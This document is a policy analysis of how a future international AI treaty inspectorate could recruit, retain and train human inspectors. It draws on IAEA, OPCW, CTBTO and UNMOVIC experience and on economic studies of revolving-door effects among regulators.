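| Direct hire | About nine months per post at the IAEA in 2011; UNMOVIC trained its first 44 within six | All members | Posts stay empty if recruitment is slow or money runs short | Managers and as many specialists as possible | Nearly everyone who judges evidence |
| Secondment | First UNSCOM team on site within two months | Lending government | Divided loyalty and early recall | About half of the specialists | Rare experts who have to stay in government service |
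| Cost-free expert | No reliable figures | Sponsoring government | Favours rich states | Building and testing tools | Projects with a fixed end |
| Roster | Under three weeks for UNMOVIC, after two years of preparation | All members, mostly when they call people up | Employers may not release people | Small, unless training starts before the treaty | Busy periods and inspections at short notice |

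At the UK institute's pace, the inspectorate could hire 18 specialists itself in the first 120 days and would have to borrow the other 22. If it recruited as slowly as the IAEA did in 2011, it would have to borrow all 40. For each month that founders can start recruiting before the treaty takes effect, it would have to borrow four or five fewer.

These first loans need stricter terms than UNSCOM had. The inspectorate should ask for more candidates than it needs, test them itself and be free to refuse any. No government should supply more than five of the 22 people, or about a quarter. Governments should promise to leave the people they lend in place for a year. They might break that promise in a political crisis, so the inspectorate should make sure that at least two people from different countries know each important site.

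Lent inspectors should sign the same undertakings as employees, and two people from different governments should approve any finding until a permanent employee can. These safeguards don't remove the lending government's power over an inspector's later career, so the loans should end as the inspectorate's own staff arrive. Lent specialists could apply for the permanent posts, as UNSCOM's remaining staff did, and some would probably be the best candidates.

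UNMOVIC planned to recruit a core staff first and the rest once Iraq had agreed to inspections. An AI inspectorate could copy this by hiring its recruiters, managers and first ten or so engineers during ratification. The engineers could choose which specialists to borrow from governments and start building tools. Governments may hesitate to pay for inspectors before they know whether the treaty will take effect, but ten engineers at $185,000 each would cost less than $2 million a year.

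Once the inspectorate is established, it should directly employ nearly all the people who read training code, test models or write findings. It could still borrow a few specialists in hardware security, and perhaps limit cost-free experts and other lent staff to a tenth of its professional workforce. That limit would still be about twice the share that junior professional officers could have made up at the IAEA.

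Governments that wanted to do more could give the inspectorate money to hire its own staff. This avoids divided loyalty, but governments can attach conditions to money too. Zhang and Inomata found that the IAEA had come to depend more on voluntary contributions, which were unpredictable and often restricted to particular purposes. A state that can no longer choose an inspector might instead pay only for inspections it likes, so salaries for the core specialists should come from the regular budget.

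## How long inspectors should serve

The IAEA and the OPCW limit most professional staff to about seven years, but both have made exceptions to keep experienced inspectors. An AI inspectorate should probably plan on seven years for most jobs, offer machine-learning engineers shorter contracts, and let the people who lead inspections and weigh evidence stay for ten years or more. If everyone left after three years, the staff would know more about current AI, but about half of them would still be learning to inspect.

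### The IAEA's seven-year limit

The IAEA's statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. It does this through "rotation", which means that staff leave the agency after a fixed number of years rather than move between posts. According to the agency's recruitment page, *Professional staff*, member states benefit when their nationals come home with new expertise, and the agency benefits from a steady supply of newcomers. A first contract typically lasts three years, and total service is normally limited to seven.

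The IAEA used to exempt inspectors from its limit on length of service because they were expensive to recruit and train, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. In the 1990s, staff whose contracts the agency hadn't renewed appealed to the International Labour Organization, which found in several cases that after about seven years of regular renewals, a person could reasonably expect another renewal. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, then formalised the limit, and from about 2009 the agency applied it to inspectors too. It still does, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (IAEA, 2025), a job notice for posts with training from March 2026.

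But the director general can grant long-term appointments, which last five years at a time and can continue until retirement. Zhang and Inomata list three conditions in their 2012 review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit: the job must need continuity, the person's work must be excellent, and their expertise must stay useful for as long as they are likely to serve. A machine-learning engineer could struggle to meet the last condition.

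In November 2011, 54% of the 419 professionals in the safeguards department held long-term appointments, compared with about 40% across the agency. Many of those with long-term appointments may have joined while inspectors were still exempt.

The agency informally limited long-term appointments to 40% of professional staff, which led to some arbitrary decisions. Zhang and Inomata heard about two equally competent people whom the agency needed. Because of the limit, one got a long-term appointment and the other had to leave. Zhang and Inomata wanted the director general to apply the written criteria consistently and document each decision. An AI inspectorate could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which jobs need continuity, instead of setting a quota for the whole staff.

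### What rotation costs

Few professionals left the IAEA because of rotation in 2011. There were fewer than 34 out of about 950, or less than 3.6%. Even this limit is probably too high, because it seems to include everyone who resigned (1.5%) as well as those whose contracts expired (2.1%). More people retired (5.1%) than left for those two reasons combined.

The IAEA's secretariat also calculated that rotation saves money. It compared two people who each serve seven years with one who serves fourteen. Recruiting a second person added €74,000 in costs but saved €150,000, a net saving of €76,000. Zhang and Inomata don't break down either figure. The savings presumably come mostly from pay, since a newcomer usually starts on a lower salary step.

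The saving of about €76,000 over fourteen years is only about €5,400 a year, and it depends on counting the work lost while the second person learns the job. If a new inspector takes 18 months to become fully competent and does half as much useful work as an experienced one during that time, the inspectorate loses nine months of work. At $185,000 a year for pay and pension contributions, that loss costs about $139,000, which is well over €76,000 at any recent exchange rate.

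Other losses are harder to express in money. Zhang and Inomata list disrupted work, weaker institutional memory, lower morale and the possibility that good candidates won't apply for a job with so little security. The number of inspectors who leave because of rotation doesn't include people who never applied. Salary calculations also can't account for violations that a new inspector might miss but an experienced one would have caught.

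Most staff who answered the Joint Inspection Unit's survey opposed rotation or wanted to reform it, though only 37% of staff responded. Most of the government representatives whom Zhang and Inomata met wanted to keep rotation. Governments get trained people back and can fill vacancies with other nationals, while staff who leave have to find new jobs.

The IAEA's latest figures suggest that its professional staff serve longer than seven years on average. Between June 2023 and June 2025, 249 of them left, or about 11% a year. If that rate continued with a stable headcount, the average person would stay a little over nine years.

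The IAEA expects 360 of its 1,136 regular professionals to leave over the next seven years, because 277 will reach retirement age and 83 are on their final contracts. If people kept leaving at the recent rate, about 870 would go. The forecast is lower because it leaves out people who will resign and those who haven't yet started their final contract. An inspectorate that hired only enough people to replace those it knew would leave would soon be badly understaffed.

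### Performance-based extensions and sabbaticals

Rockwood and colleagues think the IAEA should stop applying the seven-year limit strictly to everyone. They argue that the limit can deter the best technical candidates, deprive the safeguards department of expertise and make inspectors less independent of their governments. Inspectors who will soon need a government job are in much the same position as staff on loan from a government.

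They also see some value in rotation, because it can prevent staff from "retiring in place", which means doing little while blocking someone else's promotion. They propose instead to identify the jobs that need specialised training and institutional memory, and to extend the contracts of people who do them well. This requires managers to record poor performance in writing, which by most accounts IAEA managers seldom do. Without honest reviews, nearly everyone might get an extension.

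Rockwood and colleagues also suggest voluntary or compulsory sabbaticals at national nuclear facilities, which would refresh inspectors' skills without losing the inspectors. Sabbaticals may suit AI inspectors even better, because their skills probably go out of date faster. The proposals came from research and a two-day workshop with safeguards experts, including former IAEA staff. Rockwood and colleagues don't report a trial of either proposal.

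### The OPCW's exceptions

In 1999 the OPCW's member states adopted a staff regulation that made it a "non-career organisation" and limited service to seven years, according to an OPCW decision (2003). A policy officer's first contract lasts two years, with six months' probation, according to the OPCW's *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer P 3*.

Zhang and Inomata wrote in 2012 that everyone covered by the OPCW's policy had to leave without exception. But member states had already allowed exceptions, and they have since added more:

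- **2006:** They let the director-general extend contracts beyond seven years until April 2012, according to the OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006). They called this a one-time measure that set no precedent.
- **2011:** They extended this authority to April 2016 for verification and inspection work. The OPCW decision again called it a one-time measure.
- **2014:** They let the OPCW rehire former inspectors for up to three years after a full year away, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014). Rehired people could make up at most 20% of inspectors.
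- **2023:** They allowed up to three one-year extensions beyond the seven years, for at most ten posts at a time, according to a decision of the OPCW (2023).
- **2025:** The executive council let former staff return once for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away. The decision of the OPCW (2025) limits this to 20 posts at a time.

The best evidence of lost experience comes from the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). In 2023, 35 inspectors, about a third of the OPCW's total, reached the end of their regular terms. Of these, 21 were team leaders. If departures had been spread evenly across years, about 14 inspectors would have reached the limit that year. The pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience, so they were less ready to take over.

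These figures show that the inspectorate lost a lot of experience, but not that inspections got worse. Still, member states thought the problem serious enough to keep rehiring former inspectors, but only when no other qualified candidate was available. They also asked the director-general to have rehired inspectors mentor colleagues and add to the technical databases. They were due to review the scheme at the conference that opened on 23 November 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026).

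Member states objected to longer service partly because they wanted the posts to go to other countries. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes five meetings at which most delegations supported modest changes. Some delegations opposed the general rehiring of former staff because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Member states took another fifteen months to agree on the 20 posts.

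An AI inspectorate's members would probably have the same argument, so it would be easier to agree on the exceptions at the start than to negotiate them every few years while team leaders are leaving.

### Turnover in a staff of 200

Two formulas show how length of service affects an inspectorate whose size stays the same:

*recruits per year = staff ÷ average years served*

*share of service spent learning = training and learning time ÷ average years served*

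The table applies them to 200 staff who take 18 months to become fully competent. New IAEA inspectors start with six months of structured training, and the other 12 months are an assumed period of learning on the job.

| Average years served | Recruits per year | Share of service spent learning | Fully competent staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 75% | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 50% | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 30% | 140 |
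| 7 | 29 | 21% | 157 |
| 10 | 20 | 15% | 170 |
| 14 | 14 | 11% | 179 |

Most of the benefit of longer service comes from avoiding very short service. Raising the average from three years to seven adds 57 fully competent people without increasing the headcount, while raising it from seven to fourteen adds only about 20. With a three-year average, the inspectorate would also have to recruit 67 people every year, more than the UK institute's Research Unit added annually in its first two years.

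With a seven-year limit, average service will be less than seven years if some staff resign early. If 10% of staff resigned each year, average service would be about five years, and the inspectorate would need 40 recruits a year instead of 29. If 20% resigned, the average would be about three and a half years. At that rate, the inspectorate could lower turnover more by reducing resignations than by raising the limit.

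Short service also leaves more posts empty. If each departure left a post vacant for nine months, about 20% of posts would be empty with three-year service and 10% with seven-year service. But rotation dates, unlike resignations, are known in advance, so the inspectorate can start recruiting a year ahead. The IAEA gives its member states a forecast of vacancies for the next two years.

A new inspectorate also has to avoid the surge of departures that the OPCW had in 2023. If it hired 200 people in its first year and gave them all seven-year terms, they would all leave at about the same time. It could instead spread the founding staff's terms evenly from four to ten years. The average term would still be seven years, but only about 29 people would leave each year, from the fourth year to the tenth. The longest terms should go to people in jobs that need the most experience, and before candidates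 accept, the inspectorate should tell them how long they can stay.

### Whether turnover keeps AI skills current

The argument for shorter terms is that an engineer who left a frontier lab seven years ago may know little about how labs now train models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes in cycles of 6 to 24 months, but nobody has measured how quickly inspectors who keep working with the technology fall behind.

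Even if skills did go out of date within two years, rotation would be a poor way to keep them current. With seven-year terms, 71% of the staff would have joined more than two years ago. Three-year terms would reduce this to 33%. The inspectorate would need two-year terms to reduce it to zero, but then three-quarters of the staff would be learning to inspect at any given time.

If a recruit takes 18 months to become a competent inspector, their knowledge of lab work will be at least 18 months old by then. A three-year term leaves only another 18 months of work before the inspectorate has to train a replacement. Whatever the length of the term, the inspectorate would need some way to update the skills of serving inspectors.

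Some of that updating is easy, since inspectors could learn from a short briefing how much less computing a given capability now requires. Engineers get a practical sense of what a normal training run looks like by building and repairing training runs, and that is harder to replace.

Inspectors would keep some of that sense through their work. Someone who reads several companies' training code every quarter may see a wider range of current methods than an engineer inside one lab. But inspectors would be reading the code rather than running it, and they might have access only to the parts they need to check. The inspectorate should therefore give its engineers computing power and time to train their own models.

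New recruits don't necessarily bring fresh knowledge. A customs analyst or university cryptographer may know no more about current AI labs than the person they replace, so the argument for turnover applies mainly to people who come straight from a lab or a national AI institute.

Inspection experience stays useful longer than technical knowledge. Investigators learn how company representatives avoid awkward questions, and team leaders learn when to insist on access and when to wait for headquarters. An inspector who visits a site every quarter for seven years sees it 28 times and may notice a change that a newcomer would take for normal. With three-year terms, no inspector would see it more than 12 times. The inspectorate could record some of this knowledge in site files, but probably not all of it.

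A sabbatical could preserve that experience and update technical skills. Six months away would take up 7% of a seven-year term, while replacing the engineer halfway through would require another 18 months of learning. A national AI institute would be a good host for model evaluators. But the UK institute's researchers don't learn how companies trained the leading models, so engineers who check training runs might do better at a university or public computing centre that trains large models. A placement at a frontier lab would teach them more but create a conflict of interest.

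### Different terms for different professions

Varying terms by job has some precedent. According to *DHR Term Limits*, the UN's population agency (UNFPA) limits how long staff can serve in designated posts where it wants independence or new thinking, and treats this separately from its ordinary rotation between duty stations. An AI inspectorate could divide its staff into four groups. The numbers below are judgements for a staff of 200.

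| Profession | Staff | Planned average service | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning engineers and evaluators | 30 | 5 years | Lab knowledge dates, and outside pay is high |
| Hardware-security experts and cryptographers | 10 | 10 years | Very few people can replace them |
| Team leaders, investigators and arms-control analysts | 60 | 12 years | Their judgement improves with experience of inspections |
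| Power engineers, technicians, supply-chain analysts and others | 100 | 7 years | Replacements are easier to find, and more countries get posts |

These terms would require about 26 recruits a year, and staff would spend about 20% of their service learning. That is only slightly better than seven years for everyone. The main advantage is that experience would stay where it matters most, among team leaders and analysts, who would spend about 13% of their service learning instead of 21%.

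Machine-learning engineers could start with a three-year contract. The inspectorate would then offer most of the good ones two to four more years, with a sabbatical for those who wanted to stay longer. This may be realistic for people who see public service as a "tour of duty", as some of the UK institute's staff do. These engineers could also learn the job faster, because they already have the technical skills and mainly need to learn inspection. If learning took one year instead of 18 months, it would take up 20% of a five-year stay instead of 30%.

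Short terms make the least sense for hardware-security experts. Filling ten posts for a decade would take about 33 people from a very small field if each served three years, but only ten if each served ten years. Their skills also go out of date as researchers find new ways to break chips, but they could keep up by attacking the inspectorate's own devices between inspections.

Companies and governments that cheat would benefit if inspectors feared losing their next contract over an unwelcome finding. A panel inside the inspectorate should therefore decide on extensions, using written criteria for each job, and member states should have no vote on individual cases. The panel should tell inspectors its decision at least a year before their contracts end, so that those who have to leave don't spend their last months hurriedly looking for work at the companies they inspect.

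## Training inspectors for AI agreements

The IAEA trains new inspectors for six months, and the OPCW trains its own for 14 weeks. An AI inspectorate could probably teach a first class of 50 in about four months, after six months of preparation. Instructors would be hard to find, because few people work on AI verification and the larger AI programmes teach other subjects.

### How the IAEA trains its inspectors

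The IAEA hires people who already have a technical background. For the 2026 intake, it asked for a degree and at least five years of relevant experience, and recruits had to be available continuously from March to August. According to the IAEA, a class of 13 around 2010 included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator and an Indonesian safety engineer with 20 years' experience.

The Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards ("safeguards" are the IAEA's checks on nuclear material) lasted ten weeks in 2001 and three months around 2010. It now has ten modules and lasts six months. The IAEA Bulletin (2001) gives the fullest account of the stages, and later descriptions suggest that the order hasn't changed much:

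1. **Law and the nuclear industry.** Recruits learn what states have agreed to and how the industry produces, uses and stores nuclear material. This brings physicists, engineers and accountants to a common level.
2. **Measurement.** They learn to audit a facility's accounts, measure nuclear material without damaging it, and use cameras and seals.
3. **A practice inspection.** At a reactor, they check the records, the fresh and spent fuel, and the cameras and seals. They document everything as they would in a real inspection.
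4. **Supervised work.** They go on real inspections with experienced colleagues.
5. **Further courses.** Within a year or two, they study more measurement techniques and more complicated facilities.

Some of the later courses have little to do with nuclear physics. One trains inspectors to notice and remember features of a building that don't fit the state's declaration. Another teaches them over four days to combine many kinds of evidence into a report on a whole country. An AI inspectorate could copy both with few changes.

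The IAEA trains new inspectors in small classes. It reports that 11 inspectors finished the introductory course in the year to June 2025 and another 11 started it. A new P-3 inspector in Vienna probably takes home about $110,000 a year, so paying 11 people for six months costs roughly $600,000, excluding pensions, instructors and travel.

The department ran 46 other courses for its staff that year. It held 34 of its 78 training sessions outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states made available, often with their own staff to help. The IAEA says this access is critical for inspectors to practise their skills. An AI inspectorate would need similar access from governments or companies.

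### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The OPCW also trains inspectors in small groups. Seven inspectors finished its 14-week course in November 2020, with "substantial support" from six governments (OPCW, 2020). Another seven had graduated in December 2017 (OPCW, 2017).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) trains larger groups, but more slowly. It has a roster of experts who would search for evidence of a nuclear explosion, but no standing inspectorate. It planned its third round of training for 50 people (CTBTO, *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*). By 2019 it was training 70 scientists from 44 countries over three years (IDN-InDepthNews, *How to Search a 1000 km2 Area to Look for Evidence of Nuclear Testing?*, 2019). The roster has reached about 170, and members must refresh their skills to stay on it (CTBTO, *On-Site Inspection Training*).

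The CTBTO began a new training programme for surrogate inspectors in autumn 2023 with two courses of about a week each. According to *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme*, 36 people took the introductory course, and the full group of 77 then took one on health and safety. Trainees first negotiated around a table about how they would enter the country and what the host could keep hidden. At the end of each week, they planned a mission, took samples, argued with an instructor who played the host's representative, and wrote a report. The next course was five months later. This schedule lets people keep their ordinary jobs, but it would be too slow for an inspectorate that needed staff within a year.

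The CTBTO also runs full-scale rehearsals. The latest took place in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 people and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. The exercise cost N$150 million, or roughly $9 million, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). That is about $36,000 per participant. The previous exercises on this scale were in 2008 and 2014, so someone could spend years on the roster without taking part in one.

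### What governments do before recruitment

Some governments prepare candidates long before the IAEA advertises a post. The US Department of Energy launched the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative in 2008, after a year-long review found that American expertise in nuclear safeguards was eroding. The initiative covered policy, technology and training, and aimed in part to place more American experts at the IAEA.

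The workshop that Pepper and colleagues describe showed that preparation mattered because few applicants to the IAEA were well qualified. Between 2005 and 2008, about 200 people a year applied to become inspectors at the usual entry grade. The IAEA found about 25 of them worth interviewing and 11 well qualified, and it didn't fill all its inspector posts in any of those years. At that rate, an AI inspectorate would need about 900 applicants to find 50 well-qualified ones.

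Many IAEA jobs require knowledge of the nuclear industry plus another technical skill, so the workshop recommended teaching candidates whichever they lacked. It also proposed giving them mentors who had worked at the agency. The workshop took place as the initiative was starting, so it couldn't assess whether the initiative worked. But AI has a similar problem, since hardly anyone knows both treaty law and how labs train models.

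The IAEA also runs a traineeship for people from developing countries. It offers up to nine places for 2027, each lasting about eight months (*2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme*, 2026). Governments nominate the candidates, who study reactor physics, radiation protection and inspection procedures. The IAEA pays each trainee about €3,000 for the first month and €2,050 a month after that. Nine stipends would therefore cost about €156,000, plus flights and insurance.

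Since 1983 the traineeship has taken 191 people from 75 states. The IAEA doesn't report how many of them became inspectors, and it promises none of them a job. Many go home to work for their own nuclear authorities, which is one of the programme's purposes. The OPCW has a nine-week programme with a similar purpose. In 2024 it took 29 chemists, engineers and other specialists from 29 countries (OPCW 2024).

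An AI traineeship could help with the argument over inspectors' nationalities by preparing technicians, analysts and investigators from countries without a large AI industry. It wouldn't turn someone into a frontier machine-learning engineer in eight months. The inspectorate should record how many trainees it later hires, so that governments can judge whether the programme is worth the money.

Universities play a smaller part. The Politecnico di Milano and a European education network organise a specialised master's course in nuclear safeguards, to which the IAEA contributes lectures and workshops. The Vienna think tank VCDNP (2023) ran a five-day course that ended with a question session that included the head of the IAEA's training section. A course that short can show people whether the work interests them, but it can't prepare them to do it.

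### How many people know AI verification

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, initiated a two-day workshop on AI verification in Berkeley. About 40 people attended, including independent researchers and people from companies, universities and think tanks. They worked on the practical problems of checking what data centres compute, such as how to tap network traffic without creating new ways to spy. That attendance is the closest thing to a headcount of the field, though it misses anyone who wasn't invited or couldn't come.

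About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students analysed data on past treaties at the Alva Myrdal Centre's research sprint in April 2026, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The participants know about inspection, or have at least studied it, but the sprint wasn't designed to teach anyone how to check an AI training run.

| Group | Known size | Main subject | Does it teach verification? |
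| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley workshop | About 40 | Technical checks on data centres | It brought together people who already work on it |
| Alva Myrdal Centre sprint | About 60 | Arms control data applied to AI | Yes, mainly the treaty side |
| UK institute's course | Over 400 civil servants | What frontier AI can do | No |
| Astra Fellowship | Not stated | AI safety research | Not as its main subject |
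| MATS | Not stated | AI safety research | Only in some projects |

The British course has reached the most people, but it gives officials a basic understanding of frontier AI, according to GovInsider. Taking it might make someone a better diplomat or recruiter for the inspectorate. Astra and MATS are fellowships that help people move into AI safety research. A MATS researcher attended the Berkeley workshop, so the fellowships produce some verification specialists. Counting all their fellows as specialists would greatly exaggerate the supply.

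If nobody attended both events, about 100 people have spent at least two days on AI verification. Perhaps 40 of them know the technical side, and some of those run companies or wouldn't want to travel for a living. If a quarter of the 40 were willing and suitable, the inspectorate would have ten recruits. It would need about that many engineers at first, and later more than 25 new staff of all kinds every year.

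The shortage is worse in China. Participants in Berkeley found that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on verification for treaties. An agreement between the US and China would therefore start with experts whom China had almost no part in training. A joint course could help, especially if Chinese engineers co-wrote it.

The fastest way to increase the supply of inspectors is to train people who already have half of the necessary skills, including the UK institute's technical staff, data-centre engineers and former nuclear inspectors. There are many more of them than there are people in this field, so the inspectorate shouldn't wait for the field to grow.

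### A syllabus for two recruits

The IAEA designs training by listing the skills a job requires, teaching them and then checking whether the teaching worked. The sketch below applies that method to an engineer who has run data centres but never read a treaty, and to a nuclear inspector who has never trained a model. It assumes 16 weeks of 40 hours, slightly longer than the OPCW's course, and the hours are based on judgement.

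| Subject | Data-centre engineer | Nuclear inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty law, inspectors' rights and confidentiality | 100 hours | 30 hours |
| Interviews, evidence and report writing | 80 | 20 |
| Negotiating access with the host | 60 | 40 |
| AI chips and data centres | 20 | 100 |
| Programming and training small models | 100 | 180 |
| Checking declared workloads | 80 | 100 |
| Chip counts, power readings, cameras and seals | 80 | 50 |
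| Mock inspections | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | **640** | **640** |

Engineers who become inspectors have to unlearn some habits. An engineer who sees an unlisted cable would normally follow it through the next door, but an inspector may have to ask permission, write down the exact words of a refusal, and leave the argument to the team leader. The law classes should therefore consist mostly of cases. For example, a host might say that a locked room contains a customer's medical data, and the class would work out what the treaty allows inspectors to request and what they could accept instead.

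Nuclear inspectors already know how to check physical stock against accounts, and checking a chip register works in much the same way. Most of what they would need to learn is computing. They would write short programs, train a small language model, stop it and resume from a saved checkpoint. Doing this on two different machines would show them how much results can vary without any cheating. Instructors would then hand out a mix of real and forged training records and ask them to identify the forgeries. Forged records are inexpensive teaching material because 50 people can work on copies of the same one.

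After 180 hours of training, the nuclear inspector still couldn't judge a frontier lab's training code, but they could follow a machine-learning engineer's explanation, notice when part of a record was missing and ask the company why. That is enough skill for a team leader or someone who checks chips and cameras. A machine-learning engineer who joined the course could skip the programming classes and finish two and a half weeks early.

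These hours cover only the basics. Because AI methods change quickly, the inspectorate should also set aside perhaps two weeks a year for refresher training.

### A mock data centre

The mock inspections could take place in a hall with 100 servers. Most could be old machines that still run but have little commercial value. Four modern servers with eight H100s each would let trainees re-run parts of a real training job. At 2025 prices, those 32 chips would cost about $1 million.

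Before a team of five arrives, the instructors plant several violations:

- Five of the servers are empty cases with copied serial numbers.
- A power cable that isn't on the plans runs into the next room.
- One training record joins two separate runs.
- An "employee" gives an account that conflicts with the company's declaration.

On the first day of the exercise, the team checks the representatives' credentials and negotiates access with an instructor who plays the company's lawyer. The CTBTO gives its team leaders similar practice in dealing, on arrival, with officials. The team spends the second day checking 30 randomly chosen servers, reading training records and interviewing staff. On the third day, it questions the company about anything suspicious and writes its report. The instructors then reveal what they planted.

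If five of the 100 servers in an exercise are empty cases, a team that checks 30 at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one. About one team in six will miss them all through bad luck, so instructors should mark the method as well as the result. They should also run some inspections with no violations. Otherwise trainees will learn to expect a violation every time, and a false accusation at a real site could damage the agreement.

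### Who could host practice sites

Frontier labs have the most realistic sites, but they are poor hosts for most of the training. A lab would see what inspectors look for and could influence what they learn. It would also have to hide its own work from 50 trainees. A lab might still lend a new hall for a few weeks before installing its chips, where trainees could practise checking building plans and power cables.

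Public supercomputing centres and universities have fewer secrets to protect and are used to hosting outsiders. They usually have less of the newest hardware, though trainees don't need much of it. There is also a precedent for training at working industrial sites. At a workshop run by the OPCW and Malaysia, participants played inspectors at an operating plant, reviewing declarations and dealing with the plant's staff, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

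The best arrangement is probably for the inspectorate to have its own training hall and borrow two other sites, ideally in the US and China. It could modify its own hall as often as it liked, as the CTBTO can at its training centre near Vienna. At the borrowed sites, inspectors would learn how equipment and working practices differ between countries. If both governments hosted, neither would be the only one to learn the inspectors' methods.

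### How long a first class of 50 would take

A class of 50 makes ten teams. If each team does five mock inspections of three days, the class needs 150 days of site time. One site would take 30 working weeks, almost twice the length of the course. Three sites would take ten weeks, and teams could attend lectures while they waited. The number of practice sites therefore limits class size more than the number of classrooms does.

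The class would also need about 12 instructors. Five could come from the AI verification field, and the rest from the IAEA, the OPCW, data-centre operators and universities. Taking all 12 from the people who met in Berkeley would use nearly a third of that group, and some of them should be building verification tools instead.

Hiring the instructors, writing the lessons and fitting out the sites would take perhaps six months. With the 16-week course, the first class would graduate about ten months after preparations began. At the IAEA's recent rate of 11 inspectors a year, training 50 would take more than four years. UNMOVIC trained its first 44 within six months, but some of its staff had already inspected Iraq for its predecessor.

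Graduates would then need about a year of supervised inspections, but nobody would have enough experience of AI inspections to supervise them. The inspectorate could pair each team with a former nuclear or chemical inspector, who would judge how the team dealt with the host, and a senior machine-learning engineer, who would check its technical conclusions. The first few visits could be to companies that volunteered.

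At $185,000 a year for each person, pay would be about $2.8 million for the trainees during the course and $1.9 million for the instructors over ten months. The modern chips would cost $1 million. With a guess of $1.5 million for old servers, rent and travel, the total would be about $7 million, less than the CTBTO's exercise in Namibia cost.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to finish moving their chips. An inspectorate that started preparing when the treaty took effect would still be writing its lessons at that deadline. To have trained inspectors when the treaty took effect, it would have to start about ten months earlier, while governments were still ratifying. If the treaty failed, the graduates could work for national AI institutes, which also need people who can tell whether a company's records are true.

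## Movement of staff between labs and inspectors

An engineer who has spent a few years checking labs' training runs would be a valuable recruit for any of those labs. Studies of other regulators suggest that the hope of such a job makes many officials work harder but go easier on the firms that might hire them. An AI inspectorate would have most of the features that encourage this favouritism. There is much less evidence that people who come from industry favour their old employers. An inspectorate that turned away former lab staff would struggle to check anything complicated.

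### Two accounts of the revolving door

Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. They have two main accounts of how it affects officials who may later work in that industry.

According to the capture account, officials go easy on firms that may hire them. This can happen without a bribe or even a conversation, since an official can avoid annoying a firm they may soon ask for a job. According to the human-capital account, firms hire officials for their expertise, so officials work harder to acquire it and show it by being tough on firms.

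If capture occurs, we would expect officials to favour the firms they later join, especially when those firms are hiring. If human capital matters more, we would expect officials who leave to have been tougher or more accurate than those who stay. Both can be true of the same official, who might be strict with most firms but lenient with the one they later join. Comparing only leavers with stayers could miss this, so it also helps to compare how one official treated different firms.

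### Patent examiners, lawyers and credit analysts

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, made that comparison for just over a million US patent applications. Patent examiners often leave for the law firms that file applications. The patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't just pick the good ones from firms they like. In simplified form, the model is:

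*protection granted = θ × desire to work for the firm + protection deserved*

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, which suggests that they were trying to please several possible employers. The favouritism averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers added few jobs and 16 points in years of strong growth.

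Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality. But overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better than average at their jobs except when the applicant was a possible employer.

At the SEC, the US securities regulator, lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency seem to have been tougher than their colleagues. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 trial lawyers through 284 accounting cases filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on a measure of how much the new firm specialised in such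 defence work was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charging the chief executive. Some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it can't detect whether a lawyer persuaded colleagues not to bring one. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the study to AI inspections, because the most useful favour an inspector could do a lab would be to clear a suspicious training record.

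At credit rating agencies, the prospect of a job at an investment bank can both draw away accurate analysts and make analysts more accurate. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009. It measured accuracy using later corrections to the ratings by a separate team at Moody's. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. When an analyst's chance of such a job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

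Analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found similar favouritism in corporate ratings. Before they moved, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms they rated. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

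These four studies observe people who left, so firms may have hired officials who already sympathised with them. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) avoids this problem by using payroll data on the US government's whole civilian workforce. Officials whose base salary reaches a threshold face extra restrictions for a year after they leave. In the agencies where the revolving door matters most, 49% of regulators gave up 7.4% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold. When the restrictions began to apply at the SEC in 2014, its lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts.

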